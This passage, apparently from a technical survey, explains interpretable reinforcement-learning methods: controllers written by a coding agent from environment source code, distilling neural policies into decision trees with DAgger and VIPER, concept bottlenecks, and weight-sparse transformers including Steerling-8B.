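The code for the first rule also seems to contain a mistake. It fires the right engine if the angle is above 0.05 or the turning speed is above 0.1, and checks the opposite case only if neither is true. If the angle is 0.2 and the craft is already turning back at −0.5, the rule fires the right engine because of the angle. In the mirror image, with an angle of −0.2 and a turning speed of 0.5, it fires the right engine again because of the turning speed, whereas a symmetrical controller would fire the left one. The full program has extra rules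 for turning speed and leg contact, so it may not have this flaw, but making sure would require reading all 59 lines.

A reader can't tell from the program whether the craft will land or which landings will go badly. That depends on how strong the engines are and on how a side engine turns the craft while also pushing it sideways, and the program includes neither. In tests the program landed successfully 70 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The scoring used ten episodes per program, and if the success rates did too, the difference is a single landing. The network had the higher average reward, 214 against 143.6. A successful landing scores at least 200, so the program's failures must have averaged 12 points or less, assuming both figures come from the same episodes.

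### Controllers written from the source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, go further and give a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the environment's source code. The agent reads the code to learn how actions change the state and what earns reward. It then writes a controller, tests it and revises it, using up to 1,600 attempted episodes per task. The finished controller runs without the language model and receives the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents.

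The controllers beat the standard reinforcement learning baseline in 15 of 16 tasks, which include StarCraft battles, grid mazes, landing and walking. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, where the controllers won 85 per cent of the time and the baseline won 95 per cent. A second set of baselines, which learn a model of the environment, also beat the controllers in that battle, in one communication task and in both walking tasks.

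The table shows how many environment steps each side took to reach a fixed target score.

| Task | Written controller | Fastest reinforcement learning baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Grid maze with a locked door | 1,789 | 400,000 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 19,409 | 1,617,569 |
| LunarLander without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 |
| Two-legged walking | 529,773 | 633,333 |

These counts leave out everything GPT-6 Astra learned before it started, so they don't show that writing code is a more efficient way to learn from scratch. They do matter to someone choosing a method today who can use an existing model. The language model's cost was also modest, with averages for the four task groups ranging from about $1 to $26 per task.

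Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks without the source code, using only a task description and trial runs, and the results were often about as good. Source access raised the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. This is encouraging because many real tasks have no source code to read. But the tasks are well-known public benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra may have seen their code during training, so a private warehouse or power plant would be a harder test.

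Reading the source code helped much more when the coding agent couldn't test its controllers and had to rely on recorded data. In a simulated kitchen where the recordings contained few complete successes, controllers finished all four jobs in 92 per cent of episodes when the agent had read the source code, compared with 3 per cent when it hadn't.

Even with source code, the controllers built from recorded data did poorly at moving bodies with many joints. On MuJoCo walking and running tasks, they averaged 59.9 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while the best baseline averaged 80.6. For one walking task, the coding agent chose a controller because it closely matched the recorded actions in states that had led to high rewards. When Zhang and colleagues ran that controller, the walker ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

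The written controllers were also brittle. In the grid mazes, shrinking the agent's view from 7 × 7 cells to 5 × 5 cut success from 100 per cent to 1 per cent or less, because the programs read each piece of information from a fixed place in the input. A neural network with a fixed input size would need retraining after such a change. The coding agent instead revised each program once, without running it, and success returned to nearly 100 per cent. A single revision worked less well in StarCraft, where the controller written for eight marines against nine then won 94 per cent of battles with ten against eleven, but only 14 per cent with five against six and none with 27 against 30.

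### A readable program from an opaque author

A rule written by GPT-6 Astra isn't opaque, even though nobody can follow how the model came to write it. The program alone determines what the agent does, just as it would if a human programmer had written it and then left the company. An engineer can read the program, test it on chosen inputs and change a threshold. The comments are not a reliable guide, because they are the author's account of the code and can be wrong in the same way as a post hoc explanation of a neural network.

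Some of the programs are also hard to read. The controller for one StarCraft battle has a clear rule for retreating. A ranged unit backs away when an enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the ranged unit has just fired. But the program is more than 150 lines long and carries fifteen values from one step to the next. It also contains branches written for other battles, which never run in this one and which a reader has to recognise and ignore.

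Other controllers are opaque even though they contain no neural network. For a one-legged hopping robot, the coding agent wrote a short program that calculates each action from nearby cases among 48,000 stored examples. The robot's behaviour depends on those examples, and there are too many for anyone to read. Developers who want a readable agent therefore have to limit what the language model may write, for example by capping the length of the program and the amount of stored data.

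A program that calls a planner is a less clear case. In the grid mazes, PromptPO's policies estimate what each kind of cell does and then recalculate the best route at every step. One method they use is value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each cell is. On a 10 × 10 board with four possible moves, each round of updates compares up to 400 moves, and the method needs many rounds. So people can understand the policy as a whole ("take the best route according to the current estimates") but can't easily work out its next move by hand. With a very large decision tree, people can work out the next move by hand but can't easily understand the policy as a whole.

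Readable code can also reveal where a policy came from. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill searched PromptPO's programs for signs of borrowed solutions and found one that contained a maze layout from the simulator's public documentation. The model had no internet access, so the layout must have come from its training data. When they switched to a new layout, PromptPO still matched the best baseline. A threshold copied from someone else's controller would be harder to spot than a map, because it would look like any other number.

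## Copying an opaque agent into a decision tree

Developers can get a readable agent by training the strongest agent available, usually a neural network, and copying its behaviour into a decision tree, instead of searching for a readable agent from scratch. The tree is then put in control. The network is used only to train the tree, so nobody needs to understand it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) argues for this approach, building on earlier research suggesting that networks often beat simpler models because networks are easier to train, even when a simpler model could represent an equally good solution.

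One of their experiments fits that idea. It used cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. An older method that trains a tree by trial and error reached a reward of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice episodes. A tree copied from a network reached 200 with a single question and two leaves.

### Why the expert's own records are not enough

Fitting a tree to an expert's recorded decisions is the obvious way to copy it, but this often fails because the tree's mistakes change the situations it meets next. Suppose an expert delivery robot always keeps to the middle of the pavement, so its records contain no examples of what to do near the kerb. If the copy drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches states it wasn't trained on and may drift further.

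*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the number of mistakes the copy will make on average. Let T be the number of steps in an episode and ε the probability that the copy disagrees with the expert in a state the expert visits. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the copy would make about Tε of them. But it can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can lead to mistakes in up to T further steps, so the total can be as high as T × ε × T = T²ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that is 40 mistakes instead of 0.2. This is a worst case, but in some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

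DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", trains a copy of an expert in rounds. The expert acts first, and a program fits a copy to its decisions. Then the copy takes control, and the program records the states the copy reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The expert labels each state with the action it would have taken. The program adds these examples to the old ones, fits a new copy to all of them and repeats the process.

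Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A copy trained only on a person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike. A copy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The ordinary copy often got stuck next to an obstacle, where the expert had never been, while the DAgger copy learned to get out. The copies in both games were linear models rather than trees, but a tree faces the same problem.

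DAgger needs an expert that can supply an action for any state. This is tedious for a person but easy for a neural network, so the method is well suited to copying one agent into another.

### Spending splits where mistakes are costly

DAgger penalizes every disagreement with the expert equally. A small tree can't agree with a large network in every state, so where they disagree matters a great deal.

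Bastani and colleagues show this with an artificial task that amounts to a corridor. Suppose a trapdoor near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The expert walks left and goes down through the trapdoor. A copy that always moves left agrees with the expert at every step except the trapdoor, which it walks past, so it earns nothing, while a copy that always moves right disagrees at almost every step and earns 29.5.

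Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore weights each state by how much a mistake there could cost. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the expert takes over afterwards. Let V*(s) be the expected reward if the expert acts from the start. The weight is

w(s) = V*(s) − min Q*(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a.

Suppose a state offers two actions, worth 10 and 9.9. The expert takes the better one, so V* is 10 and the weight is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. In another state the actions are worth 10 and −50, perhaps because one drives the robot into a wall, and the weight is 10 − (−50) = 60. A mistake in the second state counts as much as 600 mistakes in the first, so if the tree can have only a few questions, training will choose ones that get the second state right.

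VIPER works in rounds:

1. The current policy controls the agent for several episodes, and the program records every state. The network has control in the first round and the latest tree in later ones.
2. The network labels each state with the action it would take, and the program adds these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. The program draws a new training set from all the examples, choosing each state with a probability proportional to w(s).
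4. A standard tree-learning program fits a tree to this set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round.

The weight has two weaknesses. It measures only the loss from the worst action, so a state with actions worth 10, 9.9 and −50 gets a weight of 60 even if the tree is likely to confuse only the first two. Some networks also have no Q* values, because their training adjusts the probability of each action without estimating its reward. For these, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network assigns to its least likely action, which may not match how much reward that action would lose.

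The original results were good, although the trees varied enormously in size.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In the first three tasks, these are the highest possible scores. For a perfect score in Atari Pong, DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER needed. However, Pong was an easier task for the tree than for the network it copied, because the network played from screen images while the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. Nobody could read the half-cheetah tree from beginning to end.

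VIPER has more trouble when the tree has to be very small. Vos and Verwer compared it with directly optimised trees of the same depth, with at most seven questions per tree. In a 12 × 12 grid where the agent must avoid holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68, on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible policy. The teacher often crossed the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy what the teacher did there. But the tree was too simple to follow the teacher's route, so it never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. VIPER did better at tic-tac-toe, where direct optimisation ran out of time.

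*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the teacher's value estimates differently, to decide where the copy needs more detail. The copy divides the states into regions and uses one linear formula in each. Where the formula's actions are poor by the teacher's estimates, the program adds regions. The copy can then stay simple in the parts of the task that are simple.

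### Trees for a team

Copying becomes harder when several agents have to cooperate, because the right action for one depends on what the others do. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) began with a method called IVIPER, which copies each agent separately while its teammates keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with expert teammates that are no longer there once the whole team switches to trees.

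MAVIPER grows the trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before it adds a level, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do and discards training examples in which too few of the agents would act correctly. It also weights the examples differently. IVIPER's weight is how much an agent would lose by taking its worst action if its teammates acted like experts, while MAVIPER averages that loss over the actions the teammates might take.

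The difference was clearest in a game where two defenders have to cover two targets, only one of which is real. An adversary tries to reach the real target without knowing which one it is. With MAVIPER, each defender's tree relied mostly on the position of a different target, so the defenders split up to cover both. With IVIPER, both trees relied mostly on the position of the real target, which left the other uncovered and could show the adversary which one was real. Against a range of opponents, the MAVIPER defenders succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes, compared with 33 per cent for the IVIPER defenders.

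Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of 6, or at most 63 questions each. When one agent used a MAVIPER tree of this depth and the rest kept their networks, its team retained more than 75 per cent of its original performance in all three test environments. Understanding the team is still harder than reading one tree, because the reader also has to work out how the trees interact.

### Pruning the copy

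A copied tree is often larger than it needs to be. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. Their method runs the tree, counts how often the agent passes through each node, removes a batch of the least-used nodes and measures the smaller tree's reward. If the reward has fallen too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. It repeats this until it finds the nodes whose removal lowers the reward too much.

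The reward check is essential because a rarely used branch may handle emergencies, and by VIPER's reasoning such a branch could be the most valuable part of the tree. But the check can only protect branches that affect the reward in the test episodes. If an emergency arises once in 10,000 episodes and the developer runs 100, pruning can remove the branch without lowering the measured reward.

In a version of the spacecraft-landing task with continuous engine control, the network averaged 262 and the tree with 1,024 leaves averaged 236.5. The average fell to 163.5 at 126 leaves but was 206.4 at 32 leaves, about 78 per cent of the network's reward. The smaller tree's higher score may be partly luck, since rewards varied widely from one episode to the next and the trees with 31 and 33 leaves averaged only 168.2 and 194.1. A developer who picks the best of many pruned trees should test it again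 on new episodes before trusting its score.

The copies lost much more reward on harder tasks, even before pruning. The half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against its network's 8,898, and the tree for a two-legged walker scored 1,815 against 3,917. The limit of 1,024 leaves is probably one reason, since VIPER's half-cheetah tree kept 96 per cent of a weaker network's reward with nearly five times as many leaves. A later section covers these losses more broadly, using Kohler and colleagues' study of about 40,000 distilled policies. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability, and they didn't test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

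### Why a tree is easier to check

A tree that is too large for people to read may still be small enough for a computer to check. Each leaf assigns one action to a box-shaped region of states. The Atari Pong tree has 385 leaves, so a program that checks single decisions has at most 385 cases. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Checking tools can rule out many patterns at once, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the network's size.

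A useful check is to measure how much the inputs can change before the agent changes its action. Suppose a robot's tree makes it brake only if its speed is above 0.5 and an obstacle is less than 2 metres away. If the robot is moving at 0.4 with an obstacle 1.5 metres away, the distance condition is already met, so the robot will brake if its speed reading rises by slightly more than 0.1. For a larger tree, a program finds the smallest input change that reaches each leaf with a different action, then takes the smallest of these.

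Checking the Atari Pong tree took under three seconds per state. Bastani and colleagues also checked a neural network trained on the same numerical inputs, with a tool called Reluplex. Four states took between 12 and 649 seconds each, and the check on the fifth had not finished after an hour. The larger DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so a smaller tree is easier for computers to check as well as for people to read.

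Proving something about a whole game is harder, because the possible cases multiply with each step. For their simplified Pong, the researchers tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from the new position, and the tree never loses. The tree had played perfectly in testing, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that situation. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

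Such a proof is only as reliable as the description of the task it uses. In cart-pole, the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a simplified version of the physics. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee other desirable properties, such as stability, which in engineering means settling at a target position. Neither the cart-pole network nor its copy was stable in this sense, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole up. To get a stable controller, the researchers had to copy a different teacher based on control theory.

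### Replacement or explanation

A copied tree can replace the original agent or explain it, and each use needs different evidence. For the braking robot from the first section, whose network relies on the warning lamp, a tree-learning program may produce a copy that uses the obstacle sensor instead. DAgger and VIPER won't reliably correct this. They collect states that the copy reaches when it drives, but its driving doesn't break the lamp's bulb, so the lit lamp and the obstacle still appear together in the new records.

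If the developer installs the tree, it accurately describes the robot, which now brakes for obstacles. But a technician who trusts the tree while the network is still in control has a false explanation, and may remove the lamp as unnecessary, after which the robot will never brake.

A tree meant to replace an opaque agent must be shown to earn enough reward when it is in control, including in rare and dangerous situations. It doesn't have to agree with the agent it copies, and can even do better by disagreeing. In Ringer and Tokic's standard landing task, the tree averaged 233, while the network it copied averaged only 149. Milani and colleagues judge their trees by performance because they intend to deploy them.

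A developer who uses the tree to explain the original network has to show that the tree is faithful to it. The tree's own reward is no evidence of that, so the developer has to change the network's inputs and compare the network's responses with the tree's predictions.

The flaw in the simplified Pong tree matters differently depending on whether the tree is used to play the game or to explain the original network. Bastani and colleagues report that the network didn't make that mistake, although they couldn't rule out others. Finding the flaw was useful to anyone planning to play with the tree, but a user who took the tree as an explanation would have blamed the network for an error it didn't make. Repairing the tree also wouldn't have changed the network.

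A tree can disagree considerably with the agent it copies. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a network that reconfigures a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree's first choice matched the network's in 78.3 per cent of test states, and the network's choice was among the tree's top three in 99.9 per cent. The tree might still work well as a replacement if its choices are nearly as good where it differs from the network, but as an explanation it gives the wrong action in more than a fifth of those test states. Developers are most likely to keep the network and use the tree as an explanation when the tree performs worse, in which case they already know that the two behave differently.

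Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to extend a proof about decision trees to the networks they were copied from. They copied the networks of five cooperating simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 questions each, and the trees agreed with the networks in 97.9 per cent of test states. Using a checking program, they estimated that the trees would cause a collision in 0.3 per cent of episodes, below the limit of 1 per cent, and found that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements in all.

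The high agreement guarantees almost nothing about the networks. Tree and network disagree in 2.1 per cent of states, which is about 4.2 disagreements in an episode of the maximum 200 steps. In the worst case, any of them could cause a crash. Farooq and Iqbal's formula therefore gives an upper bound of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, on the networks' collision probability. As they point out, this bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

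They therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of them. That is reassuring, but this evidence about the networks would be just as strong without the trees. If the trees controlled the drones instead, the checker's results would apply much more directly, although the checker still relies on a statistical model of how neighbouring drones behave. By its estimate, switching to the trees would lower the chance of capturing all three targets in time from 48.2 to 43.8 per cent.

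## Building readable parts into large neural networks

On harder tasks, a decision tree that copies a network and keeps most of its reward can be too large for anyone to read. Some researchers therefore keep the large network and restrict only part of how it works. A concept bottleneck makes the network compute named values and then base its decision on them. Weight-sparse training removes almost all the connections between neurons, so that people can trace the few that remain. Neither method reduces the network to a handful of rules or makes all of it readable.

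### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020 for models that sort inputs into classes. It splits a model into two functions:

c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c).

The input x might be a camera image. The function φ, usually a large neural network, turns it into c, a list with one number for each named concept. The function ψ, which can be as simple as a weighted sum, then calculates the output y from those numbers alone. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, developers train such a model on examples labelled with both the right concepts and the right answer, and training reduces the errors in both.

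Suppose the camera robot from the first section, with its concepts "obstacle near" and "moving fast", brakes when 4 × near + 3 × fast − 5 is above zero. A box lies in its path, but the camera network gives "near" a value of only 0.1. With "fast" at 1, the sum is 0.4 + 3 − 5 = −1.6, so the robot drives on. An engineer who looks at the two values can see that "near" is too low. If the engineer sets it to 1 by hand, the sum becomes 2 and the robot brakes, which shows that the fault is in the camera network, not the braking rule.

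This correction fixes only one decision, and the camera network will miss the next box at dusk too unless someone retrains it. A person also has to notice the wrong value in time, which is realistic for a doctor checking one x-ray but not for someone watching a robot that makes ten decisions a second. For a fast agent, the named values are more useful afterwards, when engineers investigate a crash.

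### Concepts that carry more than their names

The named values are informative only if they mean what their names suggest. In concept leakage, a value carries information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

Leakage is possible because a concept's value is a number, which can carry more information than yes or no. Suppose a network gives "sports" a value of 0.9 for articles about sportsmen and 0.8 for articles about sportswomen. Both values correctly mean "yes", so the concept looks accurate when tested. But if ψ multiplies "sports" by 20, the gap of 0.1 becomes a gap of 2 in the final score, which now depends on gender even though gender isn't in the list of concepts a reader would check. Training encourages this whenever the extra information makes the final answer more accurate.

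The explanation is still right about cause and effect, since lowering "sports" by 0.1 changes the output by exactly the amount the weight predicts. But the name "sports" is misleading. One remedy, used by Koh and colleagues, is to train ψ on the correct concept labels instead of φ's own values, so that ψ never learns to use the extra information.

A network can also learn to detect something other than what a concept's name describes. In the records of the braking robot from the first section, the warning lamp is on exactly when an obstacle is near. A camera network trained on those records could learn to detect the lamp and output "obstacle near" whenever it is lit. Its output would match every label in the records, but the robot would fail to detect obstacles once the bulb burned out.

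### An agent that watched the wrong object

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They built agents called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which pass each decision through several readable layers. One layer lists the objects on the screen, such as the ball and paddles. The next calculates relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the agent's own paddle. The agent then uses these values to choose its action. Relations matter in most games. In Pong, for example, knowing the ball's height doesn't help the agent much unless it also knows where its own paddle is.

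Reading the Pong agent's decisions showed that it relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good indicator of the ball's height. An agent can win this way, but it would do badly against an opponent that moved differently, and this can't be seen from its score.

The researchers fixed the problem by removing the opponent's paddle from the objects the agent could use, which forced it to follow the ball. With an ordinary network, they would first have had to guess that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle, then test the guess by moving or hiding the paddle. Pong suits this approach unusually well because it has only three moving objects, all easy to name. A robot in a busy street would need a much longer list of objects, and it couldn't respond to anything missing from the list.

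### Networks with almost all connections removed

A weight in a neural network is a number that sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, so a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary network, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons.

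Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this overlap. They are researchers at OpenAI, and they trained small language models on Python code. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and these were transformers, the usual kind of network for the job. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The training program adjusted all the weights in the usual way.
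2. In each table of weights, it kept the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

The training program gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It still calculated adjustments for the weights at zero, so a connection could return if it proved useful.

Nobody can read such a network from beginning to end, so the researchers looked for one circuit at a time, the small part of the network that is enough to produce a given behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program learned an on/off switch for every node (roughly, every neuron and every channel that carries values between layers). Switching a node off froze it at its average value. The program was designed to switch off as many nodes as possible while keeping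 the task error at a target, usually 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

At the same error, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. A circuit still did its task when the researchers froze the rest of the model, and the full model did that task badly when they removed only the circuit.

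One simple circuit closes a quotation in Python, where text that opens with a double quote mark must end with one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the steps. One neuron detects any opening quote mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark, copies the sign of the other neuron to the end of the text, and predicts the matching mark. The circuit has nine connections, but its four main components have 41 in total, so they probably take part in other behaviours too.

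A circuit for closing lists provides stronger evidence, because Gao and colleagues used their description of it to predict a mistake on lists longer than the original test cases. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. So the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The researchers confirmed that the full, unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

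These successes cover very little of what the models do. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues call the sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to understand but worse at predicting code. A wider network with the same number of non-zero weights is better in both respects, because those weights can go in more places. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and leading language models have many thousands of times more. A forum post also called *Weight-sparse transformers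 have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) gives the more modest aim of training one fully understandable model about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and studying how it works.

Another option is to train a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer, with small translators between the two. Gao and colleagues report early results. Because the sparse model is a copy, developers would have to show that it is faithful to the original, as they would with a decision tree.

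### A test of single weights

A circuit shows what a connection does in one task, but the connection may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters, across all kinds of text.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each as a short Python function. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, one weight affected predictions around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

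The researchers scored a description by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the description applied. For example, if removing the weight raises the model's error by 0.010 and restoring it in the described places reverses 0.008 of that increase, the description recovers 80 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight only elsewhere should recover little. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100 minus the second. If restoring the weight elsewhere recovers 20 per cent, both figures are 80, so the description scores 80 per cent, above the pass mark of 75. A description also failed if it applied to more than half of all positions, because the description "always" would otherwise recover the whole effect.

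The table shows how many of the non-zero weights passed. The stricter test used ten new sets of text, and a weight passed only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues (Python code) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
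| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same design and training text. Sparsity raised the share of non-zero weights with a reliable description from 1.5 to only 9.6 per cent. Some of the rest may do two simple jobs that a single short description can't cover. Reliable descriptions were more common for weights with a large effect on predictions, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models had one. The test covered only one type of layer, and it showed when a weight matters but not what it does.

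The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists weight-sparse training under interpretability by design. This training restricts the model in advance, but people then need separate tools to find the circuits and describe the weights. Those descriptions can be wrong in the same ways as other post hoc explanations, although there is less to describe.

### A language model with named concepts

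Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, use a concept bottleneck in Steerling-8B. The model has eight billion parameters, making it far larger than Gao and colleagues' sparse models, and 33,732 named concepts, most of them topics.

An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and then calculates a score for every possible next token. The higher the score, the likelier the token. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state h into three parts:

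h = k + u + ε,

where k is the total from the named concepts, u the total from about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and ε the residual, which is whatever remains. The score of token y is then

score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y),

where W(y) is a list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. Since k is itself a sum over concepts, the model's users can see how many points each concept adds.

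In an invented example, the word "goal" scores 4.0. The concept "football" contributes 2.7, "banking" −0.2, the unnamed concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.4. If a user removes "football" at this last step and changes nothing else, the score falls to exactly 1.3.

The sum is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the concepts. Even a thousand random lists of numbers with random names would give an exact sum, with a large residual. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the names are accurate, and both depend on training. Training penalises wrong concepts, pushes the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and sometimes drops the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

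By Guide Labs' own measurements, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6 per cent of the size of the scores, and the residual for the other 12.4 per cent. Users can't tell from the 87.6 per cent figure how much they can read, because it includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. Leaving out the residual automatically raises the figure to 100 per cent, but when Guide Labs tried this, the model's ability fell so much that they put the residual back.

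The concept names came from another language model, which tagged 44 million passages. A program then grouped the tags into concepts. In a study, nine people saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases and rated 17 per cent as incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. The study supports the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but it doesn't rule out leakage because it didn't test whether the values inside Steerling-8B carry that meaning and nothing else.

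### Removing words from the input

Madsen and colleagues also designed Steerling-8B to make it easier to find out which input words mattered. A common test is to remove a word and see how the output changes. An ordinary model may never have been trained on text with missing words, so the change in output can reflect the unusual input more than the importance of the word.

Steerling-8B learns to predict a random share of tokens that are hidden behind a special mask during training. Replacing a word with the mask therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on.

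Guide Labs scores words slightly differently. Its method moves from the mask to the real word in small steps, measures how sensitive the output is at each step, and averages the results. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, because training used either the mask or a real word, never a mixture. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the steps as states the model was trained on. Masking a whole word and rerunning the model would avoid this weakness.

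### What "inherently interpretable" means here

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if its training meets five conditions:

- The parts that the explanation refers to help to compute the output.
- The explanation predicts, within a stated margin, how the output will change if someone alters one of those parts.
- Training has prepared the model for alterations of that kind.
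- The description of each part is accurate.
- The parts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the developer reports the remainder.

A leaky "sports" concept can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. The definition also doesn't specify the margin or the share. A model in which concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the output passes if the developer requires 80 per cent and fails if the developer requires 95, so the label means little without the numbers. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand every neuron in such a model.

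The second condition holds exactly only at the last step of the calculation. To steer Steerling-8B towards a topic, Guide Labs adds the concept at earlier layers, where later layers can change its effect. At first, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. After extra training, steered text scored higher for containing the topic than text produced by asking for the topic in the prompt (1.25 against 0.91 out of 2), but lower for quality (1.06 against 1.59). The researchers tested prompting before the extra training.

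Removing a topic can also have side effects. Subtracting the concept for academic publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been lowering their probability. Guide Labs now subtracts only the part of a concept that makes words more likely.

### The cost of the concepts

Madsen and colleagues claim that adding concepts creates a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. They trained small models with and without concepts and measured how fast prediction error fell with more computing power. For ordinary left-to-right language models, ten times as much computing power lowered the error by about 13 per cent without concepts and 15 per cent with them. For models of Steerling-8B's type, the figures were about 11 and 15 per cent.

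These rates don't measure how much ability a model of a given size loses by using concepts. Madsen and colleagues think the rates are too high because the list of concepts hampers the smallest models most, taking up about 89 per cent of all their parameters, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. They therefore don't conclude that models with concepts start out worse and eventually overtake the others, which is what the rates imply if taken literally.

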